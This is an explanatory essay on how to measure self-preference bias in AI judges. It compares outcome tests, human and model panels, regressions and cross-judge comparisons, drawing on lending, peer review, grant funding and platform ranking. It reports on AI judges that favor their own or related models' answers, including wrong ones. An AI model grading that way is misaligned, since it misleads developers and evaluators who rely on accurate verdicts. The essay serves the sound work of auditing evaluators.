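Random disagreement between raters acts like flipped labels, making strong judges look more biased than they are. Tastes that raters share can bias the estimate in either direction. If raters like long, confident answers and the judge tends to write them, the ratings will overstate the quality of its answers and make its self-preference look warranted. If the judge's answers are correct but too technical for the raters to follow, the ratings will understate their quality, and an accurate vote for itself will look like favoritism. This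 underrating should grow as models become more capable than their raters.

### Panels of other models

Many researchers replace human raters with several AI judges and take a majority vote or an average. This is fast and cheap, and it works on any task, but it relies on the models to correct each other's faults. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) spells out the assumption behind this method by treating each judge's score as the answer's true quality plus that judge's own bias. Averaging the scores gives the true quality plus the average bias, and the average bias is close to zero only if the individual biases are small or offset each other. If all the judges score long answers too highly, adding more judges with the same bias won't correct the error.

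The team checked its panel of three models against human raters on 100 pairs of answers from a large and a small Llama model. The panel and the people agreed on 74 pairs, but their disagreements nearly canceled out, so the large model won 66% of the time according to the panel and 63% according to the people. That may be good enough for comparing overall win rates, which is how the team used the panel, but measuring a harmful self-preference rate requires the right label on each pair. If the panel were wrong in half of the 26 disagreements, a perfect judge whose own answer was better in 87% of pairs would appear to have a harmful self-preference rate of 50%.

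A panel of models used as the standard of quality shouldn't include the judge or related models. On HealthBench, Pombal and colleagues used a majority vote of five models from different developers as their ground truth. They measured how many times more often a judge wrongly passed its own outputs than those of unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. GPT-oss-120B, an OpenAI model on the panel, had a ratio of 1.00, which rose to 1.26 when it was removed from the panel. Its removal also raised the ratio for GPT-5, which is from OpenAI but was not on the panel, from 1.54 to 1.67. Most of the other judges' ratios barely changed.

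Removing related models from a panel doesn't make it independent, because unrelated models make some of the same mistakes. Pombal and colleagues examined cases where a program had found that every model's output broke a formatting rule, so the right verdict was always "fail". Five judges from different developers still agreed with each other more than chance would predict, so they tended to pass the same bad outputs. A panel that makes the same mistakes as the judge will hide self-preference, while one that makes the same mistakes as the rival will exaggerate it. Roytburg and colleagues used panels of unrelated models for subjective tasks, but warn that the labels may contain biases other than self-preference and recommend human labels for future work.

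### Results that exist only for the chosen option

The most convincing standard is often what happens later, such as whether a piece of code causes failures or a new employee does well. Lenders use repayment as this standard, but they see it only for the loans they approve. Jung and colleagues describe the problem in terms of potential outcomes. Each case has one outcome for each possible decision, and the data contain only the outcome of the decision somebody made. If the police don't search a pedestrian, for example, they won't find a weapon even if there is one.

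Most studies of AI judges avoid this problem by grading both answers, but it arises when people use only the output that the judge picked. Suppose two models each write a fix for the same bug, one of them judges which fix is better, and the developers merge the winner. A few months later, the developers know whether the merged fix worked, but they don't know whether the other would have, because they never ran it.

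In the earlier outcome test, the judge's own fix succeeded 42 of the 60 times the judge picked it, and the rival's succeeded 36 of the 40 times. An auditor with this record can compare the success rates but can't calculate the harmful self-preference rate, which depends on how the unused fixes would have performed. If the rival's fix would also have failed in all 18 cases where the judge's own fix failed, the judge never favored itself harmfully. But the same record is also consistent with a rate of 100%, which would be the result if the rival's fix would have worked in all 18 cases and the judge's own would have worked in all 36 cases where the rival's did.

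Hiring has the same gap. If an AI judge screens job applications, some written with the help of the same model, the employer learns only how the people it hired perform. Even their performance is an indirect measure of whether the judge was right to prefer their applications. Later results also depend on what people do after the judge decides. If reviewers fix the judge's bad choices before merging them, the failure rate won't reflect its favoritism.

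Developers can recover some of the missing information by keeping the rejected fixes and running them on the bugs that turn up later. An employer can't do that with rejected applicants, but it could ignore the judge's verdict in a small random share of close cases and see how those people do, though it would make some worse hires if the judge was right.

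## Comparing the judge's favoritism with a benchmark

The crudest benchmark test of an AI judge compares how often it picks its own answer with how often it picks the rival's. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* reports the difference between these rates for eight chatbots from 2023. The difference was 0.749 for GPT-4, 0.382 for the open model Vicuna-13b, and slightly negative for two others.

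The paper warns against treating these numbers as evidence of unfairness, because GPT-4 may have written better answers. Quality is an omitted variable because it affects the verdicts and differs between authors, but the comparison leaves it out. Quality explained much of the raw self-preference in the story-element experiment by Chae and colleagues, where the gaps ranged from −0.90 to +1.09 points. Better benchmark tests therefore include a measure of quality or compare judges in a way that doesn't need one.

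### Correcting with human votes

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* also offers a corrected measure, based on 33,000 Chatbot Arena conversations in which a user had compared two answers. It borrows a fairness rule called equal opportunity, under which a decision-maker should accept deserving members of every group at the same rate. Applied to an AI judge, the rule gives

bias = (how often the judge picks its own answer when people preferred that one) − (how often it picks the rival's answer when people preferred the rival's).

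A score of 0 means equal treatment. GPT-4's verdicts break down as follows.

| | GPT-4 picked its own answer | GPT-4 picked the other answer |
|---|---|---|
| People preferred GPT-4's answer | 1,852 | 108 |
| People preferred the other answer | 160 | 118 |

GPT-4 agreed with people on 94.5% of the pairs in the first row and 42.5% of those in the second, so its bias score is 0.520. But it picked its own answer in 90% of all the pairs, only slightly more than the 88% in which people picked it. GPT-4 wrongly chose its own answer 160 times and wrongly rejected it 108 times, and these errors mostly cancel out in the total. A leaderboard that reports only GPT-4's overall win rate would be off by about two points, but all 268 errors matter to a developer who needs every verdict to be right.

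Errors in the human votes also affect the score, for the same reason they affect the harmful self-preference rate. Suppose GPT-4's answer was really better in 97% of pairs, and random error flipped 10% of the votes. People would then appear to prefer GPT-4 in 88% of pairs, as they did in the data, and a perfect judge would get a bias score of 0.78. If error flipped only 5% of the votes and people still appeared to prefer GPT-4 in 88% of pairs, a perfect judge would score 0.37. Since people often disagree about chatbot answers, GPT-4's score of 0.520 is weak evidence that it was biased.

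### Subtracting a panel's verdict

In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues call the verdict of their three-model panel the gold judgment. Their bias score is the win rate a judge gives itself minus the win rate the panel gives it on the same pairs. They tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on 500 prompts from each of three collections, covering general instructions, translation from German, and questions that tend to elicit false answers.

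In one match between Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B, the panel gave Qwen 54.5% of the wins. Qwen gave itself 52.3%, so it underrated itself by 2.2 points. Llama judged the same answers and gave Qwen 50.0%, so it overrated itself by 4.5 points. Without the panel, the two models' judgments would have looked like mild favoritism by Qwen.

The team justifies the score with a simple model. Let δ be the difference in quality between the judge's answer and the rival's, and let b be the judge's bias toward itself. The judge picks its own answer with probability σ(δ + b), where σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) = 0.5. An unbiased judge would pick it with probability σ(δ), so the score is the average of

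σ(δ + b) − σ(δ).

The curve is steep in the middle and flat at the ends, so the same bias produces different scores in different matches. With b = 0.5, the score is 12 points if the two answers are equally good (δ = 0) but 2 points if the judge's answer is far better (δ = 3). A strong model can therefore look almost unbiased because it would win nearly every pair even without the bias.

Weak models have the opposite problem, because random guessing can give them a high score. The team had Qwen2.5 models of different sizes judge their own answers against Llama-3.1-70B's. The smallest, with half a billion parameters, scored 41.7 points, while the 14-billion-parameter version scored 2.1. The researchers concluded that larger models are less biased. However, a model that guesses at random gives itself half of the wins. If the panel gave it 5%, its score would be 45 points without any favoritism.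 The result is good evidence that tiny models are unreliable judges, but not that they favor their own answers.

### Adjusting scores for leniency

When judges score answers one at a time, leniency becomes a problem too. A judge that gives its own answers higher scores than people do may be equally generous to everyone else's. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, separate the two with a regression, a method that estimates how much each of several factors contributes to a result:

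judge's score = leniency + β × (human score) + γ × (1 if the answer is the judge's own) + λ × (1 if it is a relative's) + error.

The full version also has a term for each aspect of quality, such as completeness. β measures how closely the judge follows human opinion, and γ is the self-bias, the extra score the judge gives its own answer over another that people rated equally. For example, if leniency is zero, β is 0.8 and γ is 0.25, an answer with a human score of 0.5 gets 0.40 when a rival wrote it and 0.65 when the judge did. λ measures favoritism toward other models from the same developer.

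Nine models wrote 5,364 answers to 596 prompts and then scored all of them. Three trained annotators also scored each answer. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had positive self-bias, two older Claude models had almost none, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own answers, mainly on faithfulness to the source text. GPT and Claude judges also favored other models from their own families, but Llama and Mistral judges didn't. The typical self-bias was only about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is still enough to matter when comparing models with similar scores, because the average scores mostly fell between 0.90 and 1.

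The regression's two main assumptions are that human scores are an unbiased measure of quality and that people and judges share any other tastes, for example in length or style. If a judge likes long answers more than people do, γ will include that taste when the judge's own answers are long, and the taste can hide real self-bias when they are short. Spiliopoulou and colleagues' main conclusions held when they added answer length to the regression, changed the regression's form, dropped the weakest models, or replaced the human scores with those of unrelated models.

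Random noise in the human scores is harder to rule out. The annotators' agreement averaged 0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, partly because they gave almost everything high marks. Noise makes the estimated β too small, and the regression then attributes part of any real difference in quality to γ. If β is truly 1 and noise cuts the estimate in half, a model whose answers are 0.04 better than the rest will seem to have a self-bias of 0.02. Weak models will seem to underrate themselves. The results roughly fit this pattern. The estimates are positive for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and negative for Llama 3 8B, but the positive estimate for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo doesn't fit. Some of the measured self-bias may therefore be an artifact of noise.

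### Changing the judge instead of the answer

If several judges grade the same answers, an auditor can compare the judges with each other without measuring quality. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, did this with four families of open models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5). One judge from each family compared every pair of families on 194 prompts, in both orders, for 9,312 judgments. No judge graded its own outputs, so the study measures favoritism toward other models in the judge's family.

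Let P(j, c) be the average support that judge j gives to family c, with 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and 0.5 for a tie. Each verdict divides one point between two families, so every judge's support averages 0.5. We can then write

P(j, c) = 0.5 + b(c) + g(j, c),

where b(c) is the general strength of family c, averaged over the judges, and g(j, c) is any extra support from judge j in particular. The b terms add up to zero over the four families. The g terms add up to zero for each judge and for each family.

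The natural way to look for favoritism is to compare a judge's support for its own family, f, with its average support for the other three. The b terms of the other three add up to −b(f), and the judge's g terms for them add up to −g(f, f). Its average support for them is therefore 0.5 − [b(f) + g(f, f)] / 3, and the gap is

4/3 × [b(f) + g(f, f)].

This mixes favoritism with strength, so the judge from a strong family will look biased even if it isn't. The solution is to keep the family fixed and compare judges. The other three judges give family f an average of 0.5 + b(f) − g(f, f) / 3, and subtracting that from the related judge's support leaves

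4/3 × g(f, f).

The strength term drops out because all four judges graded the same answers. The two comparisons lead to very different conclusions in the data. Some figures below differ slightly from the published ones because of rounding.

| Family | Support from its related judge | That judge's support for other families | Other judges' support for this family | Gap within one judge | Gap between judges |
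|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 46.0% | 54.4% | +16.0 | +7.6 |
| Llama | 54.2% | 48.6% | 50.9% | +5.6 | +3.4 |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 48.6% | 45.9% | +5.7 | +8.4 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 50.1% | 42.1% | −0.4 | +7.6 |

The favoritism gap measured within one judge had a correlation of 0.95 with a family's estimated ability. Qwen, whose answers were the strongest, looked heavily biased, and Yi, whose answers were the weakest, looked perfectly fair. When Awuni and colleagues compared judges instead, the correlation with ability fell to −0.24. Qwen and Yi had the same lift, and all four lifts were positive, averaging 6.7 points.

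The factor of 4/3 arises because the other judges' favoritism also adds to each judge's lift. Suppose each judge adds 5 points to its own family's support and is otherwise fair. When the Llama judge compares Yi with Llama, its support for Yi is 5 points too low. This is one of Yi's three matchups, so the Llama judge's average support for Yi is 5/3 points too low. The gap between the Yi judge's support for Yi and the other judges' is then 5 + 5/3, or about 6.7 points, which is the average that the team found. About a quarter of each lift therefore comes from the other judges' favoritism. By the same arithmetic, a single judge with a bias of 9 points would make each of the three fair judges look biased by 1 point.

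To check whether quality explained the effect in some other way, the team had researchers compare 400 pairs of answers without knowing who wrote them. The team excluded one annotator under rules set in advance and kept the 266 pairs on which the other two agreed, 248 of which could be matched to verdicts from all four judges. On those pairs, the odds that a judge favored an answer were about 45% higher if the answer came from the judge's own family, and 47% higher after adjusting for the human verdict. Quality differences that people could see therefore don't explain the effect, although the two annotators agreed only moderately, so the adjustment may have missed some.

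The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Across 72 ways of analyzing the data, the average lift was always positive but varied from 3.9 to 23.1 points. Removing the Qwen judge reduced the average lift from 6.7 to 3.7 points.

Order effects are one source of this uncertainty. Swapping the two answers changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs, with rates from 42.1% for the Qwen judge to 78.8% for Gemma. Indecision alone can't produce a rate above 50%, because a judge that picks its preferred answer with probability p each time gives conflicting verdicts with probability 2p(1 − p). But a judge that ignores the content and picks the first answer with probability q gives conflicting verdicts with probability q² + (1 − q)², so a q of about 0.88 would produce Gemma's rate.

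Awuni and colleagues counted conflicting verdicts as ties, a common remedy that also erases any real favoritism in those pairs. Among pairs with consistent verdicts, the average lift was 21.1 points. These pairs are a selected group that includes many more of Qwen's verdicts than Gemma's, so this average isn't a better estimate.

### Ranks, scores and wins in a medical study

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* applies the same idea to newer models. Two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answered 620 questions that American physicians had asked in the course of their work. Each model then ranked all eight answers without being told who wrote them. The main measure is

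rank bias = (average rank from the other seven judges) − (rank from the judge that wrote the answer).

On average, the judges placed their own answers 1.22 ranks higher than the other judges placed them. All eight favored their own answers, from 0.32 ranks for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In 200 simulated consultations with patients, the average was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 ranks depending on conversation length.

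The judges also scored every answer from 0 to 5 on five criteria, which allows two other measures. One is a judge's score for its own answer minus the other judges' average score for that answer. The other is the raw win rate, the share of rival answers that the judge ranked below its own. The three measures often give conflicting results.

| Judge | Rank bias | Score bias | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
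| GPT-5.6 Terra | +2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | +0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | +0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

Terra gave its own answers lower scores than the other judges did, yet ranked them much higher. This is probably because Terra gives every model low scores, and the score measure doesn't adjust for that. The two Qwen models rarely put their own answers ahead of their rivals', but they did so more often than the other judges thought was warranted. An auditor who used only win rates would have missed this favoritism in both Qwen models.

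Rank bias has its own weakness, because an answer can't rise above first place. The other judges gave Claude Opus 5 an average rank of about 2, so its rank bias of 0.97 was close to the maximum of about 1. Terra's answers had more room to rise, so Opus's lower score doesn't show that it is less biased. For the same reason, we can't tell how much Opus would favor a mediocre answer of its own.

As in the study of four families, favoritism by the other judges inflates the result, because every judge that moves its own answer up pushes the other answers down. The inflation shrinks as the panel grows. With eight judges, the factor is 8/7 instead of 4/3, so an average rank bias of 1.22 corresponds to judges moving their own answers up by about 1.07 ranks.

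### When the benchmark itself is biased

Comparing judges on the same answer controls for the answer's general quality, but the other judges can still be wrong about that quality. Suppose only one of eight models knows that two drugs interact dangerously. It will include a warning in its answer and rank that answer first. If the other seven consider the warning unnecessary and rank the answer fourth, the only correct judge gets a rank bias of 3. A model with a false belief about the drugs would get the same score if it acted on that belief both when answering and when judging. In the medical study, the physicians' blinded review of the answers was still incomplete, so the measured rank bias may include both disagreements where the judge was right and disagreements where it was wrong.

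A panel can also hide any preference that all its judges share. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve judges with human annotators on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the five best judges agreed with each other at 0.46 but with the annotators at only 0.28. In 8.9% of verdicts, all five agreed with each other and disagreed with the annotator.

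Choosing judges from different developers would not have helped much. Apart from two nearly identical Llama models, judges from the same family agreed about as much as unrelated judges did (0.30 and 0.29). Excluding related models from a panel is still worthwhile, as the HealthBench results showed, but it doesn't remove preferences that most models share.

Human raters avoid this problem but have their own preferences. In the PRIMEAPE data, people chose the longer answer 60.2% of the time and judges chose it 64.9% of the time. For overall quality, the difference between judges and people grew to 9.1 points when one answer was at least twice as long as the other. It's unclear who is right, because longer answers may contain more useful detail. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* describes a user who asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 explained that it couldn't see the user's surroundings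 and then listed common blue things, while GPT-3.5 just gave a list. The human voter preferred GPT-3.5's answer, and GPT-4 preferred its own. Neither answer contains an error, so the "bias" is a difference of opinion about whether the explanation is useful.

Since panels and people have different faults, a result that holds against both is more convincing. Mikhailov and colleagues compared judges with human annotators and with unrelated judges. In nine of twelve combinations of a judge and a model from its own family, sometimes the judge itself, the judge favored the related model's answers by 5.2 to 11.0 points. Judges didn't always favor their own family, however. GPT-4o mini favored its own answers by 10.0 points but marked down those of GPT-4, an older relative, by 7.0, and Llama 3.3 70B slightly disfavored its own answers. The effect averaged 5.7 points for overall quality and only 1.7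 for safety, where annotators had called 95% of the pairs a tie. Because only one person labeled each pair before a second check, the researchers couldn't measure how often people would have disagreed.

An auditor can also replace the judge's answer with an equally correct one from another model, as Roytburg and colleagues do. This avoids relying on a judge's or rater's sense of style.

### Should the auditor control for familiarity?

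An auditor can control for too much as well as too little. Suppose the bank rejects applicants from certain postcodes where most residents are southerners, although postcode has nothing to do with repayment. If the auditor compares only northerners and southerners with the same postcode, the gap in approval rates may vanish, but the bank is still rejecting southerners for no good reason. Jung and colleagues call this included-variable bias, and they use data on 2.2 million police stops in New York to show that it can make standard tests misleading.

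For AI judges, the most important variable of this kind is familiarity, or how predictable a text is to the judge. Researchers measure it by recording the probability the judge assigns to each successive word or word fragment in the text. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* proposed familiarity as the cause of self-preference because most judges treated their own answers about the same as other models' answers when the two were equally predictable.

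Awuni and colleagues found something similar for model families. Judges assigned about twice as much probability per fragment to text from their own family as to text from other families. A shared family raised the odds of a judge's support by about 35% before the researchers controlled for how predictable the judge found the text, and by 12% afterwards. The control cut the regression coefficient for shared family by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116, which was still statistically significant. The 61% is only a rough figure, because adding a variable to this type of regression can change the other coefficients even if that variable isn't a cause. The team also measured predictability only on the first 400 characters of each answer.

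Pombal and colleagues found that familiarity did not fully explain self-preference either. Among the quarter of outputs most predictable to each judge, the judges' self-preference ratio, where 1 means no self-preference, was 1.48 for programming tasks and 1.03 for medical conversations, so some self-preference remained. The ratio was 0.94 for simple formatting instructions, which is no sign of self-preference.

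The 61% reduction is not enough to show that most of the favoritism was warranted. Suppose a judge passes 80% of predictable answers and 50% of unpredictable ones, no matter who wrote them. If 90% of its own answers and 30% of its rival's are predictable, it will pass 77% of its own and 59% of the rival's. Controlling for predictability removes this 18-point gap, but whether the gap is warranted depends on how good the predictable answers are. If 80% of them are correct, compared with 50% of the unpredictable ones, the judge is passing each author's answers at the right rate. If predictable and unpredictable answers are equally likely to be correct, the judge's preference for predictable answers gives its own work an unearned advantage.

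Some evidence suggests that style contributes to a judge's favoritism without adding quality. Chen, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both competitors' answers in the same style while keeping the content. An "attractive" style reduced Llama-3.1-8B's bias score from 18.7 to 7.2 points, and a humorous style reduced Qwen2.5-7B's from 8.4 to 5.9. If the judges had been responding only to better content, the bias scores should have stayed about the same. However, the rewriting may have removed some real differences in clarity, and it left part of the bias in place.

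The solution that Jung and colleagues propose for lenders and the police also works here. The auditor first uses all available information, including predictability, to estimate how likely each answer is to be correct or to win a human vote. The auditor then compares how the judge treats its own answers and others, controlling only for that estimate. This way, predictability counts exactly as much as it helps predict quality. Finally, the auditor calculates how large an unmeasured difference in quality would have to be to explain the remaining gap. For the self-bias of 0.02 in *Play Favorites*, a difference of about 0.02 that the annotators missed would be enough if β is close to 1. In the study of four families, the difference would have to be one that only the related judge could detect, because anything that all the judges noticed would have canceled out.

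## Checking how often the judge is right when it picks itself

In Becker's outcome test, a judge may be biased toward itself if its votes for itself are right less often than its votes for others. A judge that holds its own answers to a lower standard should show this pattern, because it votes for itself in doubtful cases where an unbiased judge would vote for the rival.

Suppose a judge with accurate estimates sees 100 deciding pairs. It puts the probability that its own answer is correct at 0.9 in 30 pairs, 0.6 in 20, 0.4 in 20 and 0.1 in 30. With a threshold of 0.5, it picks itself in the first 50 pairs and is right in 27 + 12 = 39 of them, or 78%. It picks the rival in the other 50 and is right in 39 of those too. If the threshold drops to 0.4, the judge picks itself in 20 more pairs and is right in only 8 of them. Its verdicts are now as follows.

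| | Own answer correct | Rival's answer correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge picks itself | 47 | 23 | 70 |
| Judge picks the rival | 3 | 27 | 30 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The outcome test compares the rows. The judge is right in 47 of its 70 votes for itself (67%) and in 27 of its 30 votes for the rival (90%). Its lower bar for its own outputs also reduces the number of pairs it gets right from 78 to 74. This loss corresponds to the profit that Becker's prejudiced firm gives up.

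The harmful self-preference rate uses a column instead. The judge's own answer is wrong in 50 pairs, and the judge picks it in 23 of them, so the rate is 46%. With the threshold at 0.5, the rate would have been 22%.

The unbiased judge is equally accurate in both rows only because the example is symmetrical. When one model is stronger, the two accuracies can differ even without bias. If the judge may declare ties, the table needs a third row, and the auditor has to decide in advance how to count ties.

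### Favoritism by people who know more

Journal editors often publish papers by colleagues and former students, and critics have accused them of favoritism. If editors lower their standards for people they know, those papers should turn out worse. Laband and Piette (1994), in *Favoritism versus Search for Good Papers*, checked this with citation counts. Editors occasionally published subpar papers by people they knew, but on balance their connections helped them find high-impact papers.

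Later results are mixed. According to IZA's *social ties increase the chance of getting published in economics journals*, Colussi found that papers by an editor's former doctoral students gained more than 27% in citations when that editor was in charge, but papers by the editor's faculty colleagues did not. A study of two international relations journals, covered in Daily Nous's *Do Journals Favor Affiliated Authors?*, found the pattern that Becker's test treats as evidence of bias. Compared with outside authors, authors from the institution that published the journal received 9 to 19 fewer citations when they published there instead of elsewhere.

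Researchers disagree about what some of the evidence shows. *Network effects or rent extraction* (2022) argues that other researchers have misread a well-known study as showing that top economics journals favor their editors' colleagues. Citations are also an imperfect measure of quality, as Inside Higher Ed notes in its coverage of in-group bias at journals.

Repayment is a clearer outcome. In *Cultural Proximity and Loan Outcomes* (2016), Fisman, Paravisini and Vig studied a state-owned Indian bank with more than 2,000 branches and almost three million borrowers. A branch head and a borrower counted as members of the same group if they shared a minority religion or, among Hindus, an official caste category. The bank regularly moved its branch heads, which let the researchers compare how the same group fared at the same branch under different heads.

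When the branch head belonged to a group, new lending to that group rose by 6.5%. The share of those borrowers who were over 60 days late a year later fell by 0.6 percentage points, from an average of 8.6%, whereas looser standards should have raised it. The improvement lasted after the branch head left, so it didn't come from heads extending new loans to hide bad ones. Loan sizes within the group also became more varied, as we would expect if the branch heads were better at telling safe borrowers from risky ones.

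Fisman and colleagues conclude that shared culture probably gave branch heads better information, but they can't rule out favoritism that didn't hurt the branch head. Repayment might also have been better because borrowers found it harder to let down a member of their own community. That explanation doesn't apply to AI judges, because a judge's choice doesn't make an answer more correct.

A person can also be both better informed and biased. *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017) found both in scientists who review grant applications for the US National Institutes of Health. An earlier draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2013), models a reviewer who recommends an application from another field if its expected quality is above some level U. For an application from the reviewer's own field, the threshold is U − B, where B is the bias, but the reviewer also sees that application's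 quality more clearly.

Bias raises the chances of every application in the reviewer's field, good or bad, while expertise raises the chances of good ones and lowers the chances of bad ones. To separate the two effects, Li needed to know the quality of rejected applications too. Scientists often applied with nearly finished research and published it even without the grant, so Li could match almost 100,000 applications to later publications and count the citations.

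Li treated a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Review committees had permanent members and less influential temporary ones. Li compared applicants who had been cited by the same number of committee members but by different numbers of permanent members. In the 2013 draft, each additional related permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, about as much as a quarter of a standard deviation increase in quality would. Yet removing the influence of these relationships would have lowered the quality of funded research by 2–3%. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) reports a loss of around 3% in the published version of Li's paper.

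So a judge could favor its own answers and still make better decisions than a neutral one, if it understood those answers better. For example, it might find its own style of reasoning easier to follow. But an AI judge doesn't have a branch head's private knowledge of the borrower, because everything it needs to assess is in the two answers. It also has the same gaps in knowledge when it judges as it had when it answered.

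Li's approach can be used to check this. Suppose a judge that passes or fails single answers passes 95% of its own correct answers and 60% of its own wrong ones. For other models' answers of similar difficulty, it passes 85% of the correct ones and 25% of the wrong ones. The judge is more lenient toward its own answers, whether they are correct or wrong. It is also worse at telling its own correct answers from its wrong ones, because the gap in pass rates is 35 points for its own answers and 60 points for other models'. If the judge were an expert insider, the gap would be larger for its own answers.

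### Platforms that rank their own products

Online platforms raise the same issue when they rank their own products alongside those of other sellers. The European Union's Digital Markets Act bars large platforms from ranking their own products above "similar" ones from third parties. In *The Self-Preferencing Prohibition as a Fairness Provision*, Haupt describes an Amazon search for a USB stick in which the first result was Amazon's own and cost more than the next two. The ranking might be favoritism, but buyers might also prefer Amazon's product for reasons that don't appear in the listing, such as reliable delivery.

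One rule would forbid the platform from using ownership at all, but economists have objected that this ignores differences in what buyers want. Aguiar and colleagues, and later Reimers and Waldfogel, proposed outcome-based tests instead. These compare the exposure a platform gives its own products with the exposure that would produce the best results, such as the most purchases.

Haupt turns this idea into a general definition. For each product, the platform predicts how likely a customer is to click or buy at each possible position. The predictions must be accurate on average both for the platform's own products and for everyone else's. Ownership may affect the ranking only through those predictions. If two products have the same predictions and face the same competition, the platform must treat them alike.

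The rule also covers features that reveal ownership, such as who ships the product. The platform may use them to predict purchases, but not as a separate reason to rank a product higher. The equivalent rule for an AI judge is the same standard as Hull's accurate statistical discrimination with one threshold, so it would allow the judge to use a model's track record.

A platform can't learn from past sales alone what buyers would have done under a different ranking, so Haupt suggests randomizing the ranking for a small share of traffic, such as 0.01%. An auditor of an AI judge can usually grade both answers instead. Haupt also applies the definition to AI agents that shop for people and might steer them toward products from the agent's own provider.

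### Eleven judges and seven opponents

Chen and colleagues provide the most detailed outcome data on AI judges. Their eleven judges were five Qwen2.5, four Llama and two Gemma-2 models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Every judge compared its own answers with those of the same seven opponents, which ranged from Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4o. Earlier studies often used different opponents for different judges, so a judge could look more biased just because it faced weaker opponents.

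The judges weren't told who had written the answers. They chose the first answer, the second or a tie, without any written reasoning. Each judge judged every pair in both orders. An answer won if the judge chose it both times, or chose it once and declared a tie the other time. Otherwise the result was a tie. The 500 math problems alone required 77,000 judgments.

The researchers then calculated two rates from the deciding pairs for each judge and opponent:

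legitimate share = (pairs where the judge picks itself and is right) / (all pairs where the judge picks itself)

harmful self-preference rate = (pairs where the judge picks itself and is wrong) / (all pairs where the judge's own answer is wrong).

A judge's overall figure is the simple average of its rates against the seven opponents, so every opponent counts equally, even one that supplied only a few pairs. Suppose a judge's own answer is wrong in 2 deciding pairs against one opponent, and it picks itself in both (100%). Against another opponent, its answer is wrong in 50 deciding pairs, and it picks itself in 25 (50%). The average of the two rates is 75%, although the judge picked itself in only 27 of the 52 pairs, or 52%.

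The table below gives the results for a large and a small model from each family.

| Judge | Legitimate share: math | MMLU | Code | Harmful rate: math | MMLU | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 97.3% | 84.1% | 85.1% | 86.2% | 73.5% | 62.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93.5% | 69.4% | 77.2% | 56.9% | 63.6% | 47.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.6% | 88.8% | 81.0% | 34.3% | 73.4% | 44.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.1% | 61.2% | 48.5% | 29.5% | 48.1% | 65.4% |
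| Gemma-2-27B | 81.2% | 69.1% | 86.8% | 63.6% | 46.9% | 39.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.9% | 67.2% | 59.5% | 56.5% | 47.6% | 41.8% |

Models that answered more questions correctly also picked themselves more often, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.82 on the three tasks. Since those picks were usually right, Chen and colleagues conclude that strong models favor themselves mostly for legitimate reasons. They also conclude that strong models are more likely than weak ones to favor their own answer in the rare cases when it is wrong.

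The legitimate shares support the first conclusion well. In all three families, the larger model in the table has a higher share on every task. The evidence for the second conclusion is less consistent. On math, the harmful rate rises from 57.5% for the smallest Qwen model to 86.2% for the largest, but the four Llama models all fall between 29% and 40%, with no steady increase. On MMLU, the rate generally rises with size for Qwen and Llama but not for Gemma. On code, the correlation is weak. The harmful rate therefore seems to depend on the model family and the task as well as on ability.

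Judges were instructed to assess accuracy for code, but the "quality" of the answers for math and MMLU. On math and MMLU, they may therefore sometimes have been following instructions when they voted for a wrong but clearly explained answer.

### How a judge can be 97% right and still miss most of its mistakes

The two figures for Qwen2.5-72B on math are compatible because they cover different groups of pairs. The legitimate share measures how often the judge was right when it chose its own answer. The harmful rate measures how often it chose its own answer when that answer was wrong.

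Suppose a strong model's answer is correct in 95 of 100 deciding pairs. As the judge, it picks itself in 94 of those 95 and in 4 of the other 5. Of its 98 votes for itself, 94 are right, so its legitimate share is 96%. But it misses four of its five mistakes, so its harmful rate is 80%. The first figure is useful for deciding whether to trust a particular vote, and the second for deciding whether to rely on the judge to catch its own errors.

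Becker's test also requires the success rate of votes for the rival, so neither figure alone is enough. In this example, the judge voted for the rival twice and was right once, or 50%. Its votes for itself were right far more often, so the test would show no sign of favoritism, though largely because the rival was rarely correct. Chen and colleagues don't report how often votes for the rival were right, so their results cover only half of the comparison.

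They do compare Qwen's harmful rate of 86% with the 55% of all math pairs in which it picked itself. The 55% is a poor baseline because it includes pairs where both answers were correct and a tie was a sensible verdict, so we would expect it to be lower than the harmful rate even for a judge that ignored authorship. A better baseline would be how often Qwen picked answers with the same kinds of mistakes when another model had written them.

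Some of the published numbers also contradict each other. On math, Qwen2.5-72B has a legitimate share of 100% and a harmful rate of 100% against the small model Phi-3.5. A legitimate share of 100% means that the judge never wrongly picked its own answer, so the harmful rate can't be above zero. Rounding doesn't explain the contradiction, because Qwen2.5-72B picked itself only 253 times against Phi-3.5, and a single wrong vote would have lowered the share to 99.6% or less. Similarly, Qwen2.5-3B has a legitimate share of 100% and a harmful rate of 71.4% against Mistral-7B.

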